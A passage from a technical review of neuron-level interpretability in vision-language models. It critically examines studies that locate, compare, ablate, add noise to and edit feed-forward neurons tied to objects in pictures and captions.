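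A related pattern appears in sparse features. These are directions that researchers find by training a separate network so that only a few are active at once. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026) reports that 10 of about 65,000 such features were among the 20 most active for every picture. These 10 responded mainly to general textures and areas of colour. Half of the top 20 was therefore the same for every picture, so a list of the most active features would have been a poor guide to what made a picture different. For single neurons, subtracting the average heatmap over many unrelated pictures would remove activity that always occurs at the same patch.

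Even a careful comparison of pictures with and without an object can mislead if the prompt names the object. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) identifies feed-forward neurons whose activation on a word depends on whether the picture contains the thing the word names. Suppressing them lowered accuracy on questions about absent things from 48.0% to 41.5%, while accuracy on questions about present things rose slightly. If every question in a test mentioned a horse, such a neuron could separate pictures with horses from those without, even though it would do the same for cats if the questions mentioned cats.

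### Tests with generated and edited pictures

In ordinary photographs, a horse usually appears with a rider, in a field or at the centre of the frame, so it is hard to tell which of these features a neuron responds to. Generated pictures can separate them, because researchers decide what each picture shows. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) used generated pictures to check descriptions of neurons in image classifiers. For each neuron, they took the 20 pictures that activated it most, cropped them to the active region and grouped similar crops. They used CLIP to find a description of each group, and an image generator to make new pictures from the description. Then they measured how often these pictures strongly activated the neuron.

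In one classifier, pictures made from earlier methods' descriptions of a neuron activated that neuron in 45% to 58% of cases, compared with about 86% for a newer method. One neuron responded to 98% of pictures made from "curly dense coat" but only 26% of those made from "small round beards", although both descriptions came from pictures that had strongly activated it. An explanation that fits a neuron's top pictures can therefore fail on new ones.

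Part of the improvement may come from the choice of neurons, because Ji and colleagues select those that respond much more strongly to a few pictures than to typical ones. Their test also mainly checks whether the described feature activates the neuron, not whether other features activate it equally well. For example, a generated picture of a curly coat usually shows a dog, so a neuron that responds to dogs could also pass the test for curly coats.

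For captioning models, Sato and Takagi came closer to testing the second requirement by comparing photographs of the same scene with the object present and painted out. Replacing the horse with a cow of the same size and colour would be more informative than removing it, because a neuron that responds to fur or to large animals would stay active.

Researchers could test position separately with a method from *When Do Frozen VLMs Respond to Image-Free Object-Token Edits?* (2026). The method represents each object by one token, which contains the average of the image features inside the object's outline and information about its position and size. Researchers can then delete the token, change only its position, or add a token for an object from another picture. The paper measured the model's answers, but researchers could use the same edits to test a horse neuron. Its activity should disappear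 when they delete the horse's token, stay high when they move it, and appear when they add it to a street scene. Because the model receives no ordinary patch tokens, researchers would still need edited pictures to test how the neuron responds to those.

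## Whether one neuron holds the same concept in image and text

To hold the same concept in image and text, a neuron that responds reliably to pictures of horses must also be linked to words with that meaning. The link can be in its output, if its output vector promotes words such as "horse" and "ponies", or in its input, if the neuron is active when "horse" appears as a text token. The shared meaning must hold across many inputs, since a single picture can match a neuron's words by chance.

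A neuron can be active on both image and text tokens without responding to the same concept in both. For example, it might be active on image patches of a doughnut and on the word "there", or it might be active on almost every token.

### Whether the promoted words fit the picture

Schwettmann and colleagues used 1,000 COCO photographs to test whether the tokens decoded from a neuron match the image. For each photograph, they took the 100 neurons with the highest gradient scores for the first noun of the caption and decoded each neuron's output vector into its top ten tokens. Only about half of the neurons passed the readability filter. The researchers compared the token lists from those neurons with the photograph, using CLIPScore, and with the five human captions, using BERTScore. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs so that each list was matched with the wrong photograph.

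| Text | BERTScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded tokens, shuffled pairs | .3627 | 21.74 |
| Decoded tokens, correct pairs | .3848 | 23.43 |
| The model's own captions | .5251 | 23.62 |
| Nouns from human captions | .4470 | 27.89 |

Correct pairs score higher than shuffled ones by .0221 in BERTScore and 1.69 in CLIPScore, so the neurons' tokens fit the images better than chance. The fit is loose compared with that of the human nouns, which are also a list of words rather than a sentence. On both metrics, the neurons' tokens score only about a quarter of the way from the shuffled lists to the human nouns.

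The neurons' CLIPScores are close to those of the model's own captions, but the comparison favors the neurons. Schwettmann and colleagues recorded only the best-scoring neuron for each photograph but scored just one caption, and LiMBeR-BEIT's captions are vague. The averages therefore suggest that a photograph's top neurons tend to include at least one with suitable words, but they don't show how well a typical neuron's words fit the photograph.

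The published lists for seven photographs suggest that how well the decoded words match the image varies a lot. For one photograph, which seems to show water, 14 of the 20 highest-scoring entries decode to words about rivers, swimming or the sea. For another, which seems to show sport, only 5 of the 20 decode to words about exercise, competitions or injuries. Most of the others decode to word fragments or terms such as "struct" and "kernel".

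Selecting neurons by gradient score also makes them more likely to match the picture, because the score favors neurons that raise the logit of a noun the model is about to write, and that noun usually relates to the picture. A neuron that promotes the noun directly could therefore match the picture even if it would be just as active on a different one.

### Why the match between neuron and noun is partly built in

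This problem is more serious for Pan and colleagues' direct score. In LLaVA, its top neurons matched their nouns with a BERTScore of .794, compared with .652 for the gradient score, but much of this is due to the selection method.

Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 2 when LLaVA is about to write "church". The first neuron's output vector raises the word's logit by 0.5 per unit of activation, and the second's raises it by 0.05. Their direct scores are 1.0 and 0.1, so the first neuron is far more likely to be among the top ten. It is also far more likely to have "church" among its decoded tokens, because decoding ranks words by how much the output vector raises their logits. Both results would be the same whether the first neuron had responded to a steeple, to snow or to the words "a picture of a".

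The match is not completely guaranteed, because a neuron could reach the top ten through a very high activation while raising other words more than "church". The decoded lists also contain related words, such as "churches" and "Kirche". This suggests that the output vectors represent a meaning and not just one string, but it is evidence only about the language side of the concept.

The BERTScores are hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues' baseline of highly active neurons scored .236 in LLaVA and .626 in InstructBLIP. On two other measures of similarity in meaning, the baseline did about equally badly in both models: .664 and .656 on MoverScore, and .086 and .071 on BLEURT. For the photograph of a church, the baseline's top neurons in InstructBLIP decode to emoticons and words such as "overwrite" and "reuse". A BERTScore above .6 can therefore come from words unrelated to the noun, and the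 gradient score's .652 may be close to what such words would get. The direct score's advantage, however, holds on all three measures in both models.

The top-100 neuron lists for five pictures of the same noun overlap by over 20% in LLaVA and mostly by over 40% in InstructBLIP. This overlap is evidence of a stable link between some neurons and the word, though part of it arises because each neuron's output vector is the same for every picture. The overlap also counts against the idea that one neuron alone holds the concept. Some of the shared neurons may only help the model write nouns, and repeating the test on five pictures with five different nouns would show how many do.

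### Neurons that are active on both kinds of token

Xu and colleagues studied the input link for every feed-forward neuron in LLaVA-1.5-7B rather than a selected few. They ran the model on 23,000 COCO images with detailed descriptions, taken from the model's training data, and recorded each neuron's activation on every image token and text token. For each neuron, they kept the 50 image-text pairs that activated it most.

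They then sorted these pairs by activation. A pair counts as image-activated if more than four image tokens have an activation above 2, and as text-activated if more than two text tokens have an activation above 3. These thresholds appear to be on a scale where the neuron's highest activation is 10. A pair that is only image-activated is a visual sample, one that is only text-activated is a text sample, one that is both is a multimodal sample, and one that is neither is unknown. The share of each kind among the 50 pairs is the neuron's "probability" of belonging to that type. For example, a neuron with 45 multimodal samples has a 90% probability of being multimodal.

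Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on InternVL 2.5, a newer model with 458,752 feed-forward neurons. The table gives the share of neurons with a probability above 80% for one type.

| Model | Visual | Text | Multimodal | Unknown | None above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.4% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 5.7% | about 69% |
| InternVL 2.5 8B | 8.6% | 5.6% | 3.5% | 12.8% | about 69% |

In LLaVA, 5.5% is about 19,000 neurons. In both models, multimodal neurons were most common in the late layers, and visual and text neurons in the early and middle layers. More than two thirds of all neurons had no clear type, so the four categories describe the ends of a continuum better than they describe the whole network.

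The rule doesn't compare meanings. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so five active ones cover less than 1% of the picture, and any three words in a long description are enough for the text condition. Xu and colleagues report that the active patches and words usually do match, but they base this on looking at examples. Some are convincing, such as a neuron that is active on neckties and on the words for them. Another neuron is active on patches showing zebras and on the words "walking", "running", "interacting" and "standing", which the researchers describe as a shared abstract state. It might equally respond to animals in the picture and to verbs that follow an animal in the text, which would be two related things rather than one concept.

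In LLaVA's usual input, the image comes first, so attention can carry information about it to every word that follows. A neuron that is active on the word "doughnuts" may therefore be responding to this image information rather than to the word. Running the model on the same description without the image would test this. If the activation on "doughnuts" stayed high, the neuron would be responding to the word itself.

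### Explanations by GPT-4o and their scores

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts both images and text, describe in one sentence what each neuron responds to. For each neuron, they gave the model five of the 20 most activating pairs, with the inactive patches obscured and an activation from 0 to 10 next to every word.

The researchers then tested how well the sentence predicted the neuron's activations on five other pairs from the same top 20. For the images, the program Grounded SAM 2 marked the region that fitted the sentence. Patches inside the region got a simulated activation of 1, and all others got 0. For the text, GPT-4o estimated an activation for each word. The score is the correlation between simulated and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation. For multimodal neurons, the score is the average of the image and text correlations.

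The team did this for 800 clear cases of each type. They also had GPT-4o write explanations from five randomly chosen pairs instead of highly activating ones.

| Type of neuron | LLaVA, top pairs | LLaVA, random pairs | InternVL, top pairs | InternVL, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | .160 | .140 | .148 | .132 |
| Text | .240 | .149 | .194 | .104 |
| Multimodal | .235 | .175 | .185 | .154 |

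These scores are low. A correlation of .235 means that the simulated activations account for only about 6% of the variation in the real ones. This is partly because the simulation uses a mask of ones and zeros, which can't reproduce graded activations even if the explanation is right. The published examples of visual neurons have scores from .31 to .66, well above the average of .160.

Explanations from random pairs did almost three quarters as well for LLaVA's multimodal neurons. Random pairs still carry some information about the neuron, because GPT-4o sees its activations on them, so their score isn't a baseline for a useless explanation. Scoring each neuron with a different neuron's explanation would give that baseline.

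The average for multimodal neurons also hides whether a neuron's score comes from both images and text, which matters most for a shared concept. A neuron could score .235 with correlations of .235 on both, or with .47 on text and zero on images. And because GPT-4o had to write one sentence for both, it was likely to find a common theme whether or not the neuron had one. One multimodal neuron in LLaVA responds to both doughnuts and carrots, in pictures and in words. It links image and text for each food, but describing it in one sentence would mean calling it a food neuron or leaving out one of the foods.

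### Comparing separate descriptions

A fairer test is to describe the images and the text separately, then check whether the descriptions agree. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) did this in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* for 5,000 sparse features from layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. Sparse features are not feed-forward neurons, but the same test would work for neurons.

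A larger version of LLaVA described the five images that most activated each feature and, in a separate query, the five texts that most activated it. Lanza and colleagues encoded both descriptions with the text encoders of CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN. They called a feature multimodal if the cosine similarity between its two descriptions was above .8 with both encoders.

Only 249 features had both an image description and a text description, and 132 of them passed the similarity threshold and counted as multimodal. Another 2,291 features were labelled textual and 470 visual, so multimodal ones made up less than 5% of all described features. The count depends heavily on the threshold, with 223 of the 249 features passing at .7 but only 23 at .9. Choosing between these figures would require knowing how similar the descriptions of two unrelated features are. The queries also make agreement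 more likely, because the model saw the question and answer when it described an image, and the whole image when it described a text.

Other work on sparse features suggests the same. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) notes that sparse features in vision-language models are often active only for images or only for text. The paper calls this puzzling, because training brings images and texts with the same meaning close together.

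By contrast, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, found that image and text representations of a variety of concepts match from the first layer of the language model onward. They took the direction that represents a concept in text, such as "Jupiter", and adjusted an artificial image until its representation lined up with that direction. A neuron whose input vector points along such a direction could respond to both the word and the picture, even in an early layer.

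The two findings can both be true. If image tokens differ from text tokens in some constant way, training may produce one sparse feature for pictures of Jupiter and another for the word, even though the two features share a direction. A neuron's input vector could align with the shared direction, with the difference between the features, or with a mixture of both. Shared directions therefore make shared neurons possible, but researchers still have to check each neuron.

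### Units that text and vision-language models have in common

Another way to look for shared concepts is to compare a vision-language model with a related text-only model. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic word problems to text-only models and geometry problems with diagrams to vision-language models. They counted a unit as active if removing it changed its layer's output by more than a set amount on every problem.

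Of the 6,312 units active in Qwen2.5-VL-7B or the text-only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4,703 (74.5%) were active in both. In four other pairs of models, the share ranged from 48.0% to 71.5%.

These figures are weak evidence about concepts in feed-forward neurons. Cui and colleagues count single rows and columns of attention matrices as neurons too, and most of the shared units are in the attention keys, which help determine where the model attends. Units can also be matched by number only between models that descend from the same language model, so part of the overlap is inherited. Cui and colleagues present the pair with 48.0%, LLaVA-Next-8B and a DeepSeek version of LLaMA3, as an example of different backbones, but their list of models gives LLaMA3 for both.

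Another flaw in the selection rule is that it picks units that matter on every problem, whereas a unit for a particular concept should matter only when that concept is present. When Cui and colleagues removed the shared units, all three models they tested scored zero on every benchmark, while removing as many random units mostly caused moderate losses. One benchmark consists of yes/no questions about which objects are in a picture. Even guessing would earn some points there, so a score of zero suggests that the models could no longer give usable answers at all. The shared units are evidently essential, but probably for running the model rather than for geometry or arithmetic in particular.

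Cui and colleagues did find some units with more specific effects. When they amplified one feed-forward unit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it promoted words including "cube", "square" and "round". GPT-4o classified most of the shared units as related to mathematics, based on the ten most frequent tokens after amplification. But the models were solving mathematics problems, so many of these tokens would have been frequent anyway. Amplifying the Qwen unit also doesn't show that a picture of a cube activates it.

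### Facts that change for the picture but not for the name

If one set of neurons holds a concept for both image and text, changing those neurons should change what the model writes in both cases. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, tested this with facts about particular people, animals and other things. They asked each question with only the name, with only a picture, and with both. For each version, they ranked the feed-forward neurons by Pan and colleagues' direct score.

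In InstructBLIP, the top 50 neurons for a thing's name and the top 50 for its picture had an overlap of .018, or about one neuron. For the top 1,000, the overlap was .022. When the model was given both the name and the picture, the top neurons were almost the same as for the picture alone, with an overlap of about .93. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between name and picture was higher, at about .3. Fu and colleagues conclude that these models keep knowledge about the same thing in separate pathways for text and images.

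Their example of an Angora rabbit shows why this doesn't follow directly. When they named the rabbit in text and asked LLaVA for its country of origin, the top neuron decoded to "country", "countries" and "USA". When they used a picture instead, the top neuron decoded to "Norwegian", "Turkish" and "Swedish". Both neurons help produce an answer, and neither seems to stand for the rabbit. In InstructBLIP, the top neuron for the picture decoded to "golf" and "hole", which fit neither the rabbit nor a country. The direct score finds neurons that promote the next word, so the lists can differ because the model is about to write different words. A neuron that recognised the rabbit in both forms could be missing from both lists.

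The overlap of .93 also needs a baseline, because two pictures of different animals might share nearly as many top neurons if many of those neurons are active for any picture.

The editing experiments are more informative because they measure what the model writes. Fu and colleagues changed a fact, such as a plant's common name to "Rydberg's penstemon", and then asked the model about it with and without the picture. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers after each kind of edit. FiNE is an existing method that edits selected neurons. In the last four rows, Fu and colleagues edited only the top neurons for the picture or only those for the name, as the first stage of their own method.

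| Edit | Model | Name only | With picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiNE | InstructBLIP | 68.3 | 86.5 |
| FiNE | LLaVA | 92.7 | 97.0 |
| FiNE | Qwen-VL | 79.8 | 92.3 |
| Neurons for the picture | InstructBLIP | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| Neurons for the picture | LLaVA | 63.9 | 88.5 |
| Neurons for the name | InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 60.7 |
| Neurons for the name | LLaVA | 65.9 | 25.8 |

With FiNE, the new fact held less often when the researchers removed the picture, but still held in most cases. SERAC had the largest drop in the paper, from over 99% to about 28%. It stores edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to decide when to apply them, so its failure is evidence about the classifier and not about neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights by gradient descent, carried over almost perfectly, with at least 98% correct for all three models both with and without the picture.

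The results for InstructBLIP are hard to reconcile with fully separate pathways for names and pictures. Its top neurons for the two hardly overlap, yet editing only the picture neurons gave the new answer to 86.7% of questions that used only the name, nearly as many as editing the name neurons did. In LLaVA, edits to the picture neurons mostly carried over to questions that used only the name, but edits to the name neurons gave the new answer to only 25.8% of questions with a picture.

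Transfer doesn't prove that the neurons hold a shared concept, though. An edit might make the model more likely to write "Rydberg's penstemon" whenever someone asks for a plant's common name. There are signs of broader side effects in InstructBLIP. After the edit to its neurons for the picture, its answers to unrelated questions had an average cosine similarity of only about .46 with its earlier answers. Asking the edited model about other plants, by name and by picture, would show whether the edit affected only the intended plant.

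## Removing or disturbing neurons: what happens to the caption

Researchers test whether a caption depends on a neuron by changing what the neuron adds to the residual stream, running the model again and comparing the captions. The neuron's activation and output vector do not show this dependence.

### Four kinds of intervention

**Zero ablation** sets a neuron's activation to zero, so the neuron adds nothing. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard recipe of zeroing every selected neuron and leaving all others unchanged. In a gated neuron, zeroing either of the two quantities called "activation" works, because the product of the two factors is zero if either factor is zero.

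Setting a neuron's activation to zero can affect more than the feature being studied. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 2 on nearly every image token and 2.6 on patches that show a horse. During training, the later layers have adapted to the constant 2, so removing the full 2.6 may disturb processing unrelated to horses. **Mean ablation** sets the activation to its average over many inputs, which here removes only the 0.6 that depends on the horse. Wang and colleagues prefer averages to zeros for attention heads because zeros are more likely to put the model in a state it never encounters in normal use.

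**Added noise** randomly changes a neuron's activation or its output vector but does not remove the neuron. Noise that raises the activation makes the neuron promote its usual words more strongly, while noise in the output vector changes what the neuron contributes wherever it is active.

**Weight editing** replaces a neuron's output vector with one that researchers design, usually to promote another word. The change is permanent and applies to every input.

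### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a model captions a picture "a dog on a beach", and researchers intervene on the neurons with the highest attribution scores for "dog". The table gives invented examples of what might happen.

| Outcome | New caption | What the neurons may do |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted loss | "a towel on a beach" | help the model to name the dog |
| Drift | "a man in a city" | carry information about the picture in general |
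| Breakdown | "the the the the" | keep the model able to write at all |

Only targeted loss supports the claim that the neurons have a role specific to dogs. The word "dog" is missing from all three new captions, so researchers who check only for that word cannot tell the outcomes apart.

Drift is the hardest to interpret. Each word the model generates depends on the words before it, so a single changed word near the start can alter the rest of the caption. Researchers could avoid this by feeding the model the original caption and measuring the probability it assigns to each word after the intervention. Drift also occurs when researchers remove other parts of the network. When Shanbhag and colleagues removed the 50 attention heads that contributed most to processing the image, the captions came to rely heavily on generic language patterns.

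Because of self-repair, an unchanged caption is not proof that the neurons were irrelevant either.

### Removing up to 6,400 neurons from GPT-J

Schwettmann and colleagues ranked GPT-J's neurons by gradient score for the first noun of each caption, then removed them in growing numbers, from 50 to 6,400. Removing the largest set, 1.4% of all feed-forward neurons, lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average across the COCO validation images, while removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

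This confirms that the gradient score finds neurons that matter for the word, but it also suggests that no single neuron matters much. If the noun's probability fell from 50% to 10%, its odds would fall by a factor of nine, and its logit would drop by about 2.2 relative to the other words. Over 6,400 neurons, that averages about 0.0003 each, though the top few probably contribute far more.

We can't distinguish targeted loss from drift or breakdown by the probability of one noun. The captions are more informative, and the paper prints them for eight randomly chosen examples. The table covers three of these.

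| Neurons removed | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a dog with a cat | a cake with a message written on it | a man surfing on a wave |
| 50 | a dog and a cat | unchanged | a man in a kayak on a lake |
| 100 | a lion and a zebra | unchanged | a man in a kayak on a lake |
| 200 | a dog and a cat | unchanged | a man in a kayak on a lake |
| 400 | a lion and a lioness | unchanged | a man in a kayak on a lake |
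| 800 | a tiger and a tiger | a cake | a man in a kayak |
| 6,400 | a tiger | the day | a girl in the water |

The dog caption is weak evidence of a targeted loss. The dog disappears and the caption still describes animals, but the cat disappears at the same step, even though the removed neurons were the top ones for "dog". Both animals return when another 100 neurons are removed, which would be odd if the first 100 had held the concept of a dog. LiMBeR-BEIT often names the wrong animal even without any intervention, so its choice between animals may be easy to disrupt.

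The caption for the cake image is much more robust. It stays the same until at least 400 neurons are removed, and the word "cake" still appears after 1,600 are removed. But when Schwettmann and colleagues removed only neurons with readable decoded tokens, the caption changed to "a cake for a friend's birthday" after 100 removals and to "a poster for the film" after 1,600.

When the top 50 neurons for "man" are removed, the caption for the surfing picture still mentions the man, but the surfing and the wave have changed. This is the opposite of what we would expect if those neurons were specific to "man". The same happens in two other examples, where "the team during the match" becomes "the team" and "the facade of the cathedral" becomes "the facade of the church". All eight captions still contain the noun for which the researchers chose the neurons after the top 50 are removed, but none does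 after 3,200 are removed.

This may be partly because "man" is easy to predict after "A picture of a", even with little information from the picture, while words such as "surfing" require more. If the top neurons for "man" carry general information about the scene, removing or disturbing them will affect the more specific words first.

Removing 50 readable neurons changes the caption "the bridge at night" to "the street at night", which is the best evidence for targeted loss. Removing the top 50 without the filter for readable tokens instead shortens it to "the bridge".

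Most of the eight captions changed, often towards short, generic phrases such as "the kids" or "the night", but none became gibberish, even at 6,400 neurons. With random neurons, only one of the eight captions changed, and only at 6,400, when "the facade of the cathedral" became "the facade".

### Noise on five neurons in LLaVA

Pan and colleagues needed far fewer neurons to change a caption. For each noun, they took the five neurons with the highest direct scores and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every entry of those neurons' output vectors. They show the results for a picture that LLaVA captions "a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky".

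| Noun whose neurons received noise | Result |
|---|---|
| tree | repeated mentions of "Hamon's Garden" |
| branches | a meaningless string of letters |
| leaves | a tree with branches, and "Homosassa, Florida" |
| sky | a tree with leaves, "possibly a palm tree" |
| five random neurons | caption unchanged |

The first two captions break down. In the other two, the noun disappears and the text stays fairly fluent, but other parts of the caption also change. The noise for "leaves" adds a town in Florida, and the noise for "sky" also removes the branches.

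The size of the noise makes these results hard to interpret. Individual weights in models like LLaVA are mostly a few hundredths, so noise of 0.5 is probably much larger than the original output vector. Wherever one of the five neurons is active, it now adds a large random vector to the residual stream. The gibberish may come from this vector rather than from losing the neuron's normal contribution.

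The comparison with random neurons is inconclusive because the noise that reaches the residual stream is the random vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. A neuron with an activation of 5 adds 50 times as much noise as one with an activation of 0.1. The direct score favours neurons with high activations, whereas most random neurons are probably close to inactive. Disturbing five random neurons could therefore leave the caption unchanged simply because it adds almost no noise.

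### Turning a bird into a cat

Pan and colleagues then replaced the noise with a designed change. To make the model write "cat" instead of "bird", they take each top neuron for "bird" and look for a change Δw to its output vector w that minimises

A · [(w + Δw) · u_bird − (w + Δw) · u_cat] + β ‖Δw‖

Here A is the neuron's activation when the model is about to write "bird", and u_bird and u_cat are the rows of the unembedding for the two words. The first term is how much the neuron favours "bird" over "cat", so reducing it favours "cat". The second term, weighted by β, penalises large changes.

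The formula gives u_cat − u_bird as the best direction for Δw when the activation is positive, whatever the neuron's original output vector was. The edit therefore adds a multiple of this difference to w. The penalty doesn't determine how large the multiple should be, because both terms grow in proportion to the length of Δw. If the first term outweighs the penalty, a longer Δw is always better, and the size of the edit depends on when the optimiser stops.

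The edit works in the published examples. It changed LLaVA's caption "A bird walking on the beach near the water" to the same sentence with a cat instead of a bird. The researchers designed the edit on this picture, then tried the edited model on others. It described a pigeon in a puddle on a city street as "a cat sitting in a puddle of water". Its caption for a picture of a river without a bird stayed the same word for word.

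The transfer to the second picture shows that the neurons are active for both pictures when the model is about to write "bird". The unchanged river caption suggests that they are less active at other times, or that the edit is too weak to matter when no bird is involved. Both results could occur even if the neurons did not hold the concept of a bird before the edit, because any neuron that was reliably active just before "bird", and seldom elsewhere, could carry the new vector equally well. Applying the same edit to equally active neurons with unrelated decoded tokens would test this.

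Another set of edits seems to affect the word more than the model's information about the picture. InstructBLIP originally captioned a photograph "a white cat sleeping in a tree". After edits to the neurons for "cat", it wrote "a white clock sleeping in a tree" and "a white food sleeping in a tree". Only the noun changed, and "sleeping" does not fit a clock or food, so the verb still seems to come from the cat in the picture.

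### Three methods on the same 90 pictures

Sato and Takagi ran the largest comparison of how specific the effects are. In MiniGPT-4, they selected the same number of neurons for an object with each of three methods: their own, the gradient score of Schwettmann and colleagues, and the direct score of Pan and colleagues. They applied noise to these neurons' activations at all image tokens and generated new captions for their 90 pictures.

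They report suppression, the share of captions that no longer name the target object, and retention, the share of captions for pictures of other objects that still name those objects. Both are averages over three noise levels, with ten random draws at each. The captions of all 90 pictures named the object before the intervention, so a model without noise should score 0 on suppression and 1 on retention.

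The last column of the table is suppression minus the share of other objects lost (1 minus retention). It would be zero if disturbing the neurons removed every object equally often.

| Selection method | Suppression | Retention | Suppression minus other objects lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and Takagi | .7714 | .6957 | .467 |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | .7459 | .3742 | .120 |
| Pan and colleagues | .3723 | .7350 | .107 |

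The neurons that Sato and Takagi selected by painting out the object have the most specific effect. Adding noise to the neurons chosen by gradient score suppresses the target nearly as often, but it also removes 63% of other objects from the caption.

The comparison is unfair to the direct score, because Sato and Takagi used it at the image tokens instead of the last position and applied the noise there too. Most of the neurons they obtained this way were in the final layer, where noise at an image token can't suppress anything, and this alone leads to low suppression and high retention. The .3723 therefore doesn't show how much the direct score's neurons matter at the position where they contribute to the word.

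The suppression measure also counts breakdowns as successes. When noise was added to the neurons the gradient score selected for "bear", MiniGPT-4 wrote a long row of the letter R, which doesn't contain the word "bear". At the strongest noise level, suppression for these neurons was .9223, but retention was exactly zero, so the model could no longer name any of the objects.

By contrast, adding noise to Sato and Takagi's own neurons for "bear" changed "a brown bear standing on a rocky outcropping" to "a large, dark-haired man" in the same place. For a picture of a banana on a beach chair, the banana disappeared from the caption, while the chair, the window and the ocean view remained in some form. These are among the clearest published examples of targeted loss. The method doesn't always work so cleanly. For a picture of a pizza, the new caption got stuck repeating "cut up".

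The noise levels were 40, 80 and 120. In the published examples, a difference in activation of 0.8 to 2.5 was enough for a neuron to count as responding to the object. Noise this strong can push a neuron far above its normal range as well as below it. For one picture of a bedroom, adding noise to the neurons selected by gradient score for "bed" produced "Bed Bath and Bed Bath" over and over. Stronger noise also suppressed "bed" less often, at a rate of .4890 at the lowest level and .1667 at the middle one. The noise probably strengthened the word in many of these cases. Setting the neurons to zero would avoid this problem.

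Sato and Takagi also compared the new captions with the model's captions for pictures from which they had painted out the object. These painted-out pictures show what the model would write if it had lost only the object. On BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, their method scored .4607, against .3024 for the gradient score and .4615 for the direct score. But the direct score suppressed the object only half as often as their method did. A caption that still names the object can therefore score as well as one that doesn't, since most of the other words are the same. BLEU is useful for detecting drift and breakdown, but not the loss of one word.

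### Masking and rescaling neurons for the whole task

HONES selects neurons for captioning in general rather than for a particular word. Wang and colleagues masked the top 1% of neurons, about 3,500 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and measured how far the BLEU-4 score fell on 3,000 pictures not used for the selection. They repeated the test with neurons chosen in other ways.

| Neurons masked | Fall in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fall in Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
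|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by HONES | 19.8% | 24.8% |
| Top 1% by HONES with random attention heads | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| Most often active | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Highest average activation | 11.9% | 9.9% |
| Random | 2.3% | 3.3% |

The HONES neurons seem eight times as important as random neurons, but they are less than twice as important as very active ones. In both models, ranking neurons by activity alone is enough to get more than half of the effect.

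A lower BLEU-4 score can result from targeted loss, drift or breakdown, so these figures don't show which of these happened. Wang and colleagues ran a more selective test, masking only the neurons that ranked in the top 1% for captioning but not for answering questions, reading text or matching pictures with captions. Captioning performance fell by 6.2% in LLaVA and 7.4% in Qwen, while changes on the other tasks ranged from a 2.4% loss to a 3.8% gain.

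Neurons shared by captioning, question answering and text reading mattered more. Masking them lowered the captioning score by 14.3% in LLaVA and 16.1% in Qwen, while masking random groups of the same size changed it by no more than 2.3%. The pictures all contained written text, and when the researchers covered it, masking the same neurons lowered the score by only 4.4% and 7.7%. How much a neuron matters for captioning therefore depends heavily on what the pictures show.

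The team also rescaled neurons instead of removing them, multiplying each selected neuron's activation by its own factor. They learned the factors from 2,000 pictures and left the model's weights unchanged. BLEU-4 rose from .1285 to .1407 in LLaVA and from .2240 to .2335 in Qwen. Learned factors for random neurons lowered the score slightly, to .1260 in LLaVA and .2210 in Qwen.

An improvement is in one way better evidence than damage, because an accidental change is more likely to make a model worse than better. But the learning procedure adjusts the neurons until the captions match human ones more closely, so the improvement shows only that changing the selected neurons is an effective way to adjust captions. It doesn't show that any of them stands for something in the picture. The gain was also small when the researchers kept the same factors for another set of photographs, from .097 to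 .099 in LLaVA.

### Five neurons that stop LLaVA from writing

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a model useless. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they ranked neurons by the size of their activations on pictures of ten kinds of object, then zeroed them one after another.

Interfering with just five neurons raised perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, from between 2 and 4 to more than 7,000. The model then produced only end markers or strings of repeated characters. The five neurons were the same for every kind of object tested, including dogs, cars and apples. Three are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30, counting from zero.

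The four "neurons" that the paper highlights are entries in the list of 4,096 numbers that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons in the usual sense. Removing one of these entries deletes part of the combined output of all 11,008 neurons in the layer.

The five neurons do not represent dogs, because the model also collapses without them when it receives only text. They would still pass several of the tests described so far: they are highly active on pictures of dogs, removing them makes the word "dog" disappear, and removing the same number of random neurons does almost nothing.

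The early stages of the collapse are even more misleading. On pictures of cars, removing the first four neurons lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well the caption fits the picture, from 31 to 21, while perplexity hardly changed. Lu and colleagues report that the output at this stage was already degenerating and contained stray fragments such as "archivi". A researcher who relied on the two scores alone might conclude that the model still wrote well but no longer recognized the car.

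Damaging the model's vision itself has a different effect. When the researchers masked enough of LLaVA's image encoder or projector, the captions stayed fluent but described the wrong things. They had to mask at least 17% of the units in the encoder, or 61% of those in the projector, to get this effect.

InstructBLIP is much more robust. It collapsed after losing between 1,200 and 10,600 feed-forward neurons, depending on the object. For nine of the ten kinds of object, that was less than 1% of the total. An experiment that removes the most influential 1% of a model's feed-forward neurons therefore risks breaking the model, whatever concept it is meant to test.

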